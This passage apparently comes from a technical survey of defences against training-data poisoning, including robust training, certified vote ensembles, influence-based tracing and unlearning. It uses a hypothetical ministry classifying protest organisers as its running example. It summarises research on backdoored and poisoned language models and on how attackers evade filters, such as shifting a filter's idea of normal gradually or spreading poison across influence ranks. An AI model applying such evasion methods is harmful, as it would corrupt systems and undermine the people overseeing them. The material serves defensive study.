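The defences described so far are used to find poisoned data. Other methods limit how much poison can change the model when some of it gets into the training data. If these methods worked well enough, the ministry would not have to recognise every false report or altered photograph, and would have less need for human reviewers.

### Ignoring examples that don't fit

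*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) builds on the observation that image classifiers usually learn clean examples sooner than bad ones. Its method trains a model briefly, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, trains again on only those, and repeats. Each round reconsiders every example, so a clean example that an early model wrongly rejected can be restored later, which is not possible with a loss filter that runs once.

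This method, called trimmed training, can tolerate a large share of false labels. When 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, and all the mislabelled images in a class had the same wrong label, trimming raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. A model trained only on the correctly labelled images reached 90%. Shen and Sanghavi also planted backdoors by mislabelling images that contained a visible trigger. The number of these images equalled 5% of one class. Trimming cut the attack success rate from at least 96% to at most 1.3%, but only if they stopped the early rounds of training before the model learned the poison.

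Shen and Sanghavi's proof covers a much simpler case, a linear model whose training data have false labels but accurate content. If the clean share is above a certain threshold and the software keeps fewer examples than are really clean, each round at least halves the model's distance from the correct one, until only a small error from ordinary noise remains. To meet the second condition, a defender has to guess how much of the data is bad. In most of their label tests, Shen and Sanghavi knew the true clean share and set the share to keep five percentage points below it. The ministry would not know the true share.

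Trimming also fails if the poison is easy for the model to learn, as happened in the language-model tests of loss filtering. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports a similar problem with clean-label images. The images that made the attack work did not have the highest loss, and dropping high-loss images mostly removed clean data. The paper's own defence instead uses each image's gradient, which describes how training on that image would change the model's parameters. It drops images whose gradients are unlike any others in their class.

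### Sever, a filter for gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues developed another gradient filter in *Sever* (2018). They reason that poisoned examples can change a model substantially only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. Their program trains a model on all the data, then scores each example as the spectral signatures method does, but using gradients instead of features. It drops the examples with the highest scores, retrains on the rest and repeats.

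The researchers proved a guarantee against an attacker who sees all the data and replaces any examples up to a small share ε. It requires that the gradients of the clean examples vary by at most σ² in every direction, and that their average is close to what unlimited clean data would give. With a probability of at least 90%, the program then produces a model for which:

remaining gradient ≤ γ + C·σ·√ε

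The remaining gradient measures how strongly training on unlimited clean data would still change the model, γ is the imprecision of ordinary training, and C is a constant. The limit does not depend on the number of parameters. Simple outlier filters tolerate a poisoned share of the data of only about 1/√d in a model with d parameters, which is 1.4% for a spam classifier with 5,116 parameters and 0.003% for a model with a billion.

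Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron emails, using the attack that Koh and colleagues had designed to evade filters. Test error without poison was 3%. With 1% poison, Sever's error never exceeded 7.3%, while the other defences had worst-case errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% poison, Sever's error reached 13.5% in the worst case. The model had classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so they had no gradient and Sever could not detect them until it had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less in the six attacks that had caused trouble.

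Sever's guarantee covers average performance on ordinary data, so a model could meet it and still fail to detect anyone wearing a green scarf. The proof for trimmed training has the same limitation. Both methods are better suited to preventing general damage to performance, which a routine test would probably reveal.

### Differential privacy

Researchers originally designed differential privacy to protect the people whose data a model learns from. It adds randomness to training so that removing or changing any one example would probably leave the model much the same. In a neural network, this usually means capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to their sum.

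A model that depends little on any one example is also harder to poison. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) measure an attack by its cost, a positive number that falls as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants. They proved that if the attacker changes k training examples, then on average:

cost after poisoning ≥ cost before × e^(−k·b)

Here b is the privacy budget, which is smaller when training adds more noise. The result holds for any attacker goal, including a backdoor, and does not depend on what the poison looks like. With b = 0.1, an attacker must change at least seven examples to halve the cost and at least 24 to cut it by 90%.

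The protection weakens exponentially as the number of poisoned examples grows. With b = 0.1 and 250 changed examples, the formula rules out practically nothing. To guarantee that 250 examples could not halve the cost, the ministry would need a budget below 0.0028, while Ma and colleagues used budgets of 0.1 to 1 in their experiments. A budget that small would require so much noise that the model might be useless.

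Their attacks succeeded with enough poison. Changing 100 of the 1,598 examples in a wine dataset, for instance, made a model rate one bad wine closer to good. But the attacks achieved less than the formula allows, either because the protection is better than the proof guarantees or because stronger attacks exist. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* mentions a clean-label attack on images that worked despite differential privacy.

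The cap and the noise also affect honest data. The same noise that can keep the model from learning a handful of false reports can also keep it from learning a new habit that appears in only a handful of posts.

### A vote among separate models

Certified training offers a guarantee for each individual prediction. It produces a certificate, a proof that the prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are poisoned. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the first such method for neural networks that covers poison of any kind. It works as follows:

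1. The software computes a number, called a hash, from each training example and uses it to assign the example to one of k separate parts.
2. It trains one model on each part, without letting the models share any data.
3. When a new input arrives, every model votes on the answer, and the answer with the most votes wins.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. Otherwise, an attacker could move other examples between parts by inserting one. Training on the same data must also always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi ensured this by sorting the examples in each part and fixing the random choices in advance.

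The proof follows from the way the data are divided. An inserted example goes into one part, so it can affect only one model and change only one vote. The worst it can do is move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The certificate is therefore half the lead, rounded down:

certificate = ⌊(winner's votes − runner-up's votes) ÷ 2⌋

If the runner-up would win a tie, the software first subtracts one from the lead.

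Suppose the ministry trains 1,000 models and uses them to classify a photograph. The result is 620 votes for "bystander", 379 for "organiser" and one for "unclear". The lead is 241, so the certificate is 120. If an attacker inserts 120 examples and each one moves a vote from "bystander" to "organiser", "bystander" still wins 500 to 499. With 121 examples, "organiser" could win 500 to 499, but only if every example went into a different part and moved that model's vote from "bystander" to "organiser", so 121 would often not be enough.

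Changing an existing example counts as two steps, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may go into a different part. The same certificate therefore covers only 60 altered examples.

The certificate also applies to backdoors. If an organiser wears a scarf as a trigger, the models vote on the photograph with the scarf, and the lead in that vote determines the certificate. A certificate for a photograph of the same person without the scarf would not apply to the one with it.

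### What the vote costs

Levine and Feizi tested the method in 2020 on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The certified size below is the number of inserted or removed training examples at which half of the test images were still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Certified size | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
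| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | none | 44.5% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |

The certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so strong protection requires many models, which leaves less data for each. With 1,000 models, each one learned CIFAR-10 from about 50 images and was right only 23% of the time on its own. The single model that Shen and Sanghavi trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached 92.4%. Results on digits were much better because digits can be learned from very few examples.

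Levine and Feizi got better results when they assumed that an attacker could change labels but not images. Every model could then learn from all the images, and only the labels had to be divided among the models. On CIFAR-10, this version certified half of the images against 392 false labels, with an accuracy of 89%. It could protect the ministry against informants who mislabel its camera footage, but not against suspects who write the posts the ministry trains on.

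If the ministry divided its million monthly items among 1,000 models, each would get about 1,000 items. If 5,000 of the million were labelled "organiser", each model would see about five of those. Voting would also make it hard for the system to learn anything new. The 500 posts about a new way of arranging meetings would reach only about 390 of the models, which is less than a majority. A majority vote that resists a few hundred poisoned examples will also resist a few hundred genuine ones, unless the models can infer the new method from what they have already learned.

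In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tried the method on small versions of 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes. A single model chose the right class 52.5% of the time. A vote of three models was right 35.9% of the time and a vote of 16 was right 18.3% of the time, although 16 models can certify a prediction against at most eight inserted examples. Accuracy fell less, from 97.0% to 83.2%, on an easier task that gave a model 100 guesses. To find how many models a dataset can support, they suggest dividing its size by an estimate of how many examples the task requires.

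Training many models can require only a moderate amount of computing. Wang and Feizi made each model narrower as the number of models increased, and their 16 small models took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one. However, the small models took 78 seconds to classify 50,000 pictures in large batches, while the large model took 14.

The vote often helps even when there is too much poison for a certificate. With 32 poisoned pictures and a large visible trigger, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against the single model and 23% of the time against the vote of 16 models, each of which received two poisoned pictures on average. With 384 poisoned pictures, or about 24 per model, it succeeded more than 97% of the time against both. A single-pixel trigger was harder to learn. With 3,843 poisoned pictures, that attack succeeded 81% of the time against the single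 model and 2% of the time against the vote.

### Larger certificates and fewer models

Researchers have since improved the method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents a version that trains several models on each example, in a fixed pattern that still limits how many votes one example can affect. Wang and Feizi describe two other variants. One holds a run-off between the leading answers, which increases the certificates. The other trains each model on data from a different period, which protects against attackers who start too late or stop too soon.

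Training methods may not get much better at withstanding poison unless models can learn from less data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least n clean examples, no method can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned ones in a dataset of N. If the conjecture is true, deep partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient models. It would also mean that if the ministry needed 10,000 items to train a good classifier, no defence could protect a dataset of a million items against more than on the order of 100 poisoned ones.

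Levine and Feizi assumed that a single poisoned example always changes a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many false labels each model can withstand. In one CIFAR-10 test, ten models had a median certificate of 219 false labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same type. Levine and Feizi's version had reached 392 with 1,000 models of another type, so the improvement is mainly that the method needs far fewer models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that one model trained on all the data could have better certified accuracy than a vote. However, their calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it covers false labels but not altered content.

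A police database also records who knows whom, so its records depend on one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to such networks. The items may be related, as long as changing one does not move another to a different part. The ministry might be able to use the same principle to protect itself against dishonest people instead of individual poisoned posts. If it assigned all of a person's posts to the same part, a certificate of 120 would cover 120 dishonest people, however much each wrote. This would require a reliable way to tell people apart, and one large labelling contractor could still supply labels to every part.

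### Certificates for generated text

A certificate for a classifier covers one answer from a short list, but a language model writes one token at a time, each token depends on the earlier ones, and the number of possible texts is enormous. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines two guarantees for language models. An output is stable if an attacker who changes at most k training examples cannot alter any token in it. It is valid if such an attacker cannot make the model produce an output from a list of harmful ones.

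Validity is often easier to guarantee. Suppose 100 models choose the next word in a police report, and 50 vote for "bystander", 45 for "passer-by" and five for "organiser". An attacker can make "passer-by" win by moving three votes, so the word is stable against only two poisoned examples, but this change would be harmless. To make "organiser" win, the attacker must move 29 votes to it, leaving it with 34 and the other two words with 33 each, so the output is valid against 28 poisoned examples.

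Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on tool-calling, in which a model chooses a program to run and fills in the details. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter language model and fine-tuned each copy on its 100 examples. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the copies' vote to a different valid call. The vote was for the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

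Running the 500 copies one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. At that speed, a million items would take about 58 processors a month, which a government could afford. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of poisoned examples fell to 163.

The guarantees were much weaker for preference alignment, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers used 20 copies of each of three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In 86% to 95% of responses, a simple vote guaranteed that a single poisoned example could not change the first token. The guaranteed text averaged about six tokens, or about eight with a run-off. Against nine poisoned examples, the simple vote guaranteed the first token in only 10% to 46% of responses.

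Validity lasted longer, for an average of 20 to 25 tokens before an attacker with one poisoned example could force the next token of an unsafe answer, and eight or nine tokens with nine poisoned examples. A collective version, which assumes that the attacker must divide the poison among many prompts, guaranteed more than 21 tokens even with nine poisoned examples. That version would be of little use to the ministry if its opponents wanted to hide only one person, because they would not need to divide the poison.

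The vote also worked against a real attack with far more poison than any certificate covered. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, after a trigger question. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model, but always less than 6% of the time with the vote. Ghitu and Wicker list instruction following among the tasks they certify, but report no separate experiment on it.

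Some of the certified text may be of little use. When Ghitu and Wicker had the models vote on five-token phrases, later phrases had larger certificates, partly because the models tended to default to standard refusals. The certificates also cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies in the tool-calling test came from the same original model, so a backdoor in that model could have affected every vote.

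### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that an answer will stay the same, but the answer may be wrong. If the police arrest many bystanders and label them all as organisers, most of the models will learn the same mistake. The ministry could then have a large certificate for a false answer even though nobody sabotaged the data.

To use a certificate, the ministry also needs to know how many training examples its opponents might control. Limiting how much each person can contribute helps. If the limit is ten items, a certificate that covers 120 examples protects against 12 dishonest people, unless they use fake accounts or poison from earlier months is still in the training data.

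Most of the certified sizes are too small to cover attacks that have worked in practice, such as the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents, or with 50 to 90 examples in fine-tuning. Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 images against nine insertions, while the attacks in the tests of spectral signatures used 250 or 500. The certified sizes for digits and tool-calling are comparable to these numbers, but digits are unusually easy to classify, and the tool-calling models had already learned most of what the task required. To guarantee a prediction against 250 insertions, the ministry would need at least 500 models that all agreed, or 1,000 models with about three-quarters in agreement.

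Many of its predictions would have smaller majorities, especially when the evidence about a person was mixed. The vote would at least identify these cases, and a ministry with reviewers could ask them to check each one. A fully automatic system would have to either ignore the person or act on a prediction that a few false reports might have changed.

Software can divide the data, train the models and calculate the certificates without a reviewer. Someone still has to decide how much poison to prepare for, because using more models gives larger certificates but worse predictions, and no one can tell from the data or the certificates how many people are lying. If attackers poisoned 900 of the 1,000 models, the wrong answer could win by 900 votes to 100, and the software would still calculate a certificate of 400 for it.

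## Tracing bad behaviour back to the examples that caused it

Suppose that poisoned data gets past every defence and the ministry's model starts classifying a known organiser as a bystander. Software can use this mistake to search the training data for the examples responsible, remove them and repair the model. Most programs that do this calculate influence scores, which estimate how much each training example changed the model's behaviour on a given input.

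### The influence function

The obvious way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the model without it, but for a million items that would take a million training runs. The influence function, which comes from statistics, estimates the result without retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, define the influence of a training example z on a test case t as:

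I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The last term, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the loss on the training example z. It gives the direction of parameter change that makes the model predict z worse. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the gradient into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where other examples constrain the parameters. The first gradient, ∇L(t), measures how much that change affects the loss on the test case t. A positive result means that giving z more weight makes the model worse on t, while a negative result means it makes the model better.

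Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, its estimate of the probability that a visitor to a café is an organiser. It learns from ten reports about visitors who are all organisers. Eight correctly label the visitor an organiser (1), and two falsely label the visitor a bystander (0). If the loss is half the squared difference between θ and the label, training sets θ to the average label, 0.8. The test case is another organiser, so the correct label is 1. The gradient of the loss is θ minus the label, which is −0.2 for the test case and for each true report, and 0.8 for each false one. H, the second derivative of the loss, is 1.

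Influence of a false report: −(−0.2) × 1 × 0.8 = +0.16

Influence of a true report: −(−0.2) × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.04

Removing one of ten examples reduces its weight from one tenth to zero, and the formula predicts that deleting one false report will lower the test loss by 0.016. Retraining on the other nine examples lowers it by 0.014. The predictions for the two false reports add up to 0.032, which is more than the entire test loss of 0.02. Defenders usually want to remove a group of examples, which makes the formula less accurate because it describes very small changes in weight.

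### Searching with and without a known failure

Self-influence is the influence of a training example on itself, so it can be calculated without a known failure to trace. In the café example, its size is 0.64 for a false report and 0.04 for a true one, because the false report disagrees with most of the data. When Zhu and Cangelosi ranked a standard collection of handwritten digits by self-influence, 16 of the top 20 were mislabelled or ambiguous. But in tests by Zeng and colleagues, self-influence was one of the scores that did worse than random picking against at least one attack. It finds examples that a model has trouble fitting, so it can miss the poison that is easy to fit.

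A search that starts from a failure scores every training example by comparing it with the prediction that went wrong. Examples that are strange but unrelated to the failure should get low scores.

The full calculation is too expensive for large models, since the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10^18 entries. TracIn, a popular approximation, leaves it out:

TracIn(z, t) ≈ Σ η · (∇L(z) · ∇L(t))

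The sum runs over copies of the model saved during training, and η reflects the size of the training steps. A positive score means that z helped the model give the answer in t. To trace a mistake, the software can use the wrong answer as t and look for the examples that supported it. Another approximation, TRAK, compresses the gradients and combines scores from several trained models.

These methods can miss poison even when the failure is known. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, trained models on 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Models trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while models trained with them always answered "airplane". The 150 examples were clearly responsible, yet none of the standard methods consistently ranked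 them among the five most influential. The models had learned them so well that their losses, and therefore their gradients, were tiny.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy divides each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. In tests with images, speech and text, their version of TracIn often found every malicious example without flagging any clean ones.

### Rank, check the meaning, unlearn

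Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, built a complete defence around influence scores for models that summarise documents. Their simulated attacker left the documents alone and altered the summaries, by reversing the sentiment, adding toxic language, changing a fact or giving a skewed picture of a demographic group. The defence has four steps:

1. It fine-tunes a model on all the data, poison included.
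2. It estimates each example's average influence on the model's loss over 1,000 clean documents, and keeps the 20% of examples with the largest scores in either direction.
3. Other programs check what those examples mean. One flags a negative summary of a positive document, for instance, and another flags a summary that contradicts its source.
4. It trains the model in reverse on the flagged examples, so that their loss goes up instead of down, and stops if the model's ordinary summaries get noticeably worse.

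Thota and Nilizadeh report that the top 20% of examples contained 87–89% of the poison and the top 10% contained 71–73%. Their detailed results for data that were 10% poisoned are lower, at 71–86% for the top 20% and 53–69% for the top 10%, depending on the model and the attack.

Ranking by influence would be a very wasteful filter if the ministry used it alone. If the top 20% of a million items included 88% of 250 poisoned items, deleting those 200,000 items would remove 220 poisoned items and 199,780 clean ones, or about 900 clean items for each poisoned one. Deleting only the top 10% would remove about 180 poisoned items and 99,820 clean ones. Either way, the clean items lost would be those with the most effect on the model.

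The check of meaning is therefore essential. After it, 86–96% of the flagged examples were poisoned, but the data again contained 10% poison. If 90% of the flagged examples were poisoned, the defence wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the clean ones. At the same rate, it would flag roughly 11,000 of the ministry's clean items, and only about one flag in 50 would be correct.

The programs in step 3 also look for particular kinds of harm. The software can check a false summary against a document it can read, but a false report about a protest organiser contradicts only events outside the database. When Thota and Nilizadeh tested an adaptive attacker who spread the poison evenly across examples with high, medium and low influence, the share of poison found fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, though unlearning still removed most of the damage.

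Someone must also vouch for the 1,000 clean documents. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that a defender without clean documents could use the examples with the lowest influence instead, but their adaptive attacker put a third of the poison among those examples.

### Do influential examples cause the behaviour?

Finding known poison near the top of a ranking does not show what else ranks highly, or whether the top examples taught the model the behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models whose training they controlled. They chose a property that a model could learn, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on all the data and another on the same data without the sentences that contained that property. When only the first model passed a test, it had presumably learned the answer from those sentences. The team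 then counted how many of those sentences each influence method ranked in its top ten.

The results depended heavily on the property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the right pattern. The best figure was about 50% for two other grammatical patterns and 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". A simple keyword search found the reflexives perfectly. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten examples mentioned both things the fact connects.

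In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two names in it, such as Paris but not France. These sentences are not necessarily mistakes. Sindlinger and colleagues point to other research suggesting that models get some of their factual answers from how often a name occurs, without learning the connection between the names. Their largest model trained on only 5.6 billion tokens, so the pattern may differ in larger models.

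If the ministry traced why its model treats people in green scarves as bystanders, it might get a list that mixes planted photographs with ordinary pictures of scarves and of bystanders. An investigator could look up who sent each one. A program that deleted the whole list would lose good data, and the ministry might punish honest informants if it treated the list as evidence of sabotage. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores can lead to "unwarranted blame".

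### Removing influential examples

Some researchers have improved models by deleting the examples that the scores flagged. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary training data that look harmless but weaken a model's safety. They started with models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They tried to tell the insecure code from matching secure code using only how similar the gradients of each were to those of the models' harmful answers. Guessing would rank an insecure example above a secure one 50% of the time, and this method did so 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model.

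They then ranked the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of 43,469 known unsafe answers, and removed the top 20%. An automated attack that tricks models into answering harmful requests worked 47.7% of the time on a small Qwen model trained on the full dataset and 37% of the time on one trained on the filtered dataset. When a language-model judge chose which 20% to remove, the attack worked 47.3% of the time. The gradient method also did better than the judge with Llama and Olmo models, and mostly preserved the models' other abilities.

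Computing the gradients took an hour on eight high-end processors, so a ministry with a million items a month could easily do the same, but it would first need a collection of bad outputs. Unsafe answers are easy to collect because they look alike no matter who receives them. Wrong "bystander" answers are harder to collect because that answer is wrong only for certain people.

Deletion has worked less well elsewhere. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples that made four language models more or less willing to decline unanswerable questions. They selected 2.5% of the training data by influence score, then retrained the models with those examples deleted or counted twice. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. The selected examples did matter, because when the researchers rewrote the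 answers in them instead, the models' behaviour changed strongly in the intended direction.

One likely reason is that many other examples teach the same thing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that influence functions may overlook this redundancy when only removing the whole group would have a measurable effect. Poison is often redundant too, since an attacker may submit hundreds of examples with the same message. But the clean data doesn't teach a planted backdoor, so deleting all of the poison should work better than deleting a few of the many examples that teach a model when to decline.

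The scores also change from one training run to the next. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) found that a training example for a digit classifier could score as important or unimportant depending on when it came up in training. They developed a score that accounts for this randomness. To test it, they added 50 instructions with answers slanted against Joe Biden to a Llama model's fine-tuning data. With their score, more than 60% of the slanted examples ranked in the top 20% of the data, compared with 44% for a variant of TracIn. A defender who removed that top 20% would still have kept more than a third of the slanted examples.

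### Starting from a report

The best tracing results come from a method that uses no gradients. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studied code-completion models that had learned from poisoned examples to insert security flaws. When a user reports a flawed completion, a language model describes the flaw. A search program then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model checks which of them contain the same flaw.

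In most tests, the data had 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, the same proportion as 250 items in a million. The method missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while the ten older methods tested missed between 17% and all of them. In one test it wrongly flagged 40 clean files, so about one flag in three was correct, far better than the ministry could expect from a general filter. It also worked with 8 million clean files. Tracing a failure took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. After the researchers removed the files it found, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

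A known failure helps because it gives the software something to search for. The search is easiest when the poison resembles the bad output, as when insecure code in the training data leads a model to write insecure code. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a harder case, in which the poisoned and clean instructions were almost identical apart from a short trigger and the sentiment of the answer. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, gradient methods did poorly, but a method that also used the model's internal representations found nearly all of the poison. With clean-label photographs, the failure might be that the model labels an organiser as a bystander, and the photographs that caused it would show nothing that a written description could capture.

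Gao and colleagues assume that users report failures honestly. At the ministry, an organiser whom the model had correctly flagged could complain that they were only a bystander. If the software accepted the complaint, it would trace the decision to the accurate reports behind it and delete them. The organiser would have removed good data without submitting any poison. Gao and colleagues recommend a light human review to screen out false reports.

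### Unlearning the poison

Deleting poisoned examples from a dataset does not change a model that has already trained on them. The surest remedy is to retrain without them, if the defender has found them all. Unlearning tries to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. One method, which Zhu and Cangelosi describe, uses the influence function again:

θ(new) = θ + (1/n) · Σ H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

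The sum runs over the examples to be forgotten, and n is the size of the dataset. In the café example, forgetting both false reports moves θ from 0.8 to 0.96, while retraining without them would give 1.

Thota and Nilizadeh's reverse training eliminated the poisoned behaviour in 85% of cases on average, compared with 100% for retraining. Reverse training took 14 minutes and retraining took 18, but calculating the influence scores took another 14 minutes, so reverse training saved time only if the defender had to repeat the repair. With their larger models, retraining took several hours and each round of unlearning took about eight minutes. *MUBox* (2025) reports that the success of unlearning varies widely with the type of attack and its setting, even when the defender knows exactly which data are poisoned.

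The defender usually does not know which examples are poisoned. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that retraining fails when some poison goes undetected, because the new model learns the trigger again from what is left. The paper proposes unlearning methods that need only some of the poisoned examples. Its own version reduced the model's accuracy by 1.41 percentage points on average, compared with 5.68 for the method it built on.

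The ministry retrains every month, so it would probably delete the examples it had traced and wait for the next version, or return to an earlier model in the meantime. If it found 220 of 250 poisoned examples, the remaining 30 might be too few to maintain a backdoor. If it found 150, the remaining 100 could be enough, since Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 examples to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning.

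### The failure that nobody reports

Tracing can begin only after someone or something has noticed a failure. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces wrong answers to passages in the text a model was given, lists four ways this can happen: a user reports the failure, a fact-checking program detects it, another defence flags it, or developers find it while testing.

Any complaints to the ministry would come mainly from people it had wrongly flagged, because organisers it had missed would keep quiet. Poisoned examples that hide organisers are therefore the least likely to prompt a trace, even though they help organisers most. An engineer who knew of an organiser might wonder why that person had never been listed, but without engineers the ministry would need an automatic alarm to catch such omissions.

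If the model classified someone as a bystander and another agency later arrested that person for organising a protest, software could match the two records and start a trace. This works only if the second record is independent of the model. If the police mostly arrest people the model has flagged, those it overlooks will rarely appear in the arrest records, and the model will seem more accurate than it is.

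A test of the whole model could also detect poisoning. Thota and Nilizadeh found that poisoned summarisers became unusually sensitive to small changes in a document's opening sentences. Their measure of this sensitivity averaged 3.0 for clean models and at least 8.2 for poisoned ones, and it separated the two groups completely. But they designed it for poison that works without a trigger, and it relies on a tendency of summarisers that a classifier of suspects may not have.

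Hammoudeh and Lowd's method comes closest to removing the need for someone to report bad behaviour first. An ordinary prediction usually depends weakly on many training examples. They reason that an attacker who can add only a few examples needs each one to have a strong influence, so a prediction the attacker has changed should depend on an unusual number of highly influential examples. Their program looks for predictions with this pattern, traces them to the examples responsible and removes those examples, without knowing whether any of the predictions are wrong. In a backdoor attack, finding one affected input is usually enough to disable the trigger for almost all the others.

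With this program, the ministry could find that the answer "bystander" for a photograph of someone in a green scarf rested on a small, tightly related group of training pictures. But a genuine new habit that appears in only a few posts might produce the same pattern, and the ministry might delete those posts. The ministry would also have to choose which predictions to examine. Hammoudeh and Lowd assume that a defender checks the cases it is concerned about, and those are unlikely to include a person the model classifies as harmless. Checking a million predictions against a million training items would take a trillion comparisons a month, though compressed gradients like those of Reddy and colleagues might make that practical.

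The ministry could also have officers investigate a random sample of the people its model had cleared. If 200 of a million cleared people were organisers, a sample of 1,000 would have only an 18% chance of including any of them. Officers would have to investigate about 15,000 people to raise that chance to 95%.

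## Repeated retraining and automatic release tests

The ministry trains a new model every month, so an attacker has many chances to poison it. Each version also affects which data the next one is trained on. A saboteur can therefore make a change too small to set off any check, wait until a new model has been trained with it, and then make another.

### Moving the filter's idea of normal

Some filters learn from past data what counts as normal, and an attacker can shift that standard gradually. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a program that monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when traffic is unusual. Every week it deletes the traffic it flagged and retrains on the rest. Before flooding a target with traffic, their attacker sends junk traffic along the same route. The program retrains on any junk it fails to flag and learns to treat it as normal.

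Without poisoning, 3.67% of the floods escaped detection. When the attacker increased the average traffic on the route by 5% a week, half of them escaped after three weeks. With increases of 15% a week, more than 70% did. An attacker who had only one week needed to increase traffic by about 18% for half the floods to escape. At growth rates of up to 5%, the program deleted only about a twentieth of the junk. At 15% it deleted much more at first, but within about a month it had learned to accept most of the junk at that rate too.

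Rubinstein and colleagues defended against poisoning by measuring the spread of the traffic with medians, which a few extreme values barely affect. They report that poisoning had little effect on the resulting detector.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can push a simpler filter. This one computes the average of its past data and accepts a new example only if it lies within a distance r of that average. Accepted examples then count towards the average. The attacker does best by always submitting an example at the very edge of the permitted zone. If D is how far the average has moved, in multiples of r, then:

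Filter keeps all past data: D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Filter keeps only n examples at a time: D = i/n

Filter keeps n at a time and the attacker supplies a share ν of new data: average D ≤ ν ÷ (1 − ν)

Here i is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of examples the filter starts with. If n is 1,000, an attacker needs about 19,000 poisoned examples to move the average by 3r when the filter keeps all its data, but only 3,000 when it discards old data. Keeping all the data hardly helps against short moves, since a move of 0.18r takes about 197 poisoned examples instead of 180. None of the 20 kinds of web attack that Kloft and Laskov tested required a longer move than that.

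A cap on the attacker's share of the data works better, because the average then stops moving however long the attack lasts. Using real web traffic, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to succeed, depending on the kind of attack. When they simulated the attack that needed 15.2%, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

The cap has to apply to whatever the filter averages. If 250 of the ministry's million items are poisoned, they can move a single national average by only 0.00025r. But the ministry might keep a separate average for each district, and in a district that supplies 2,000 items a month, 110 poisoned ones would make up 5.5%. If it kept a profile of what is normal for each suspect, the suspect would supply nearly all the data in that profile and could move it almost without limit.

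### Poison that accumulates

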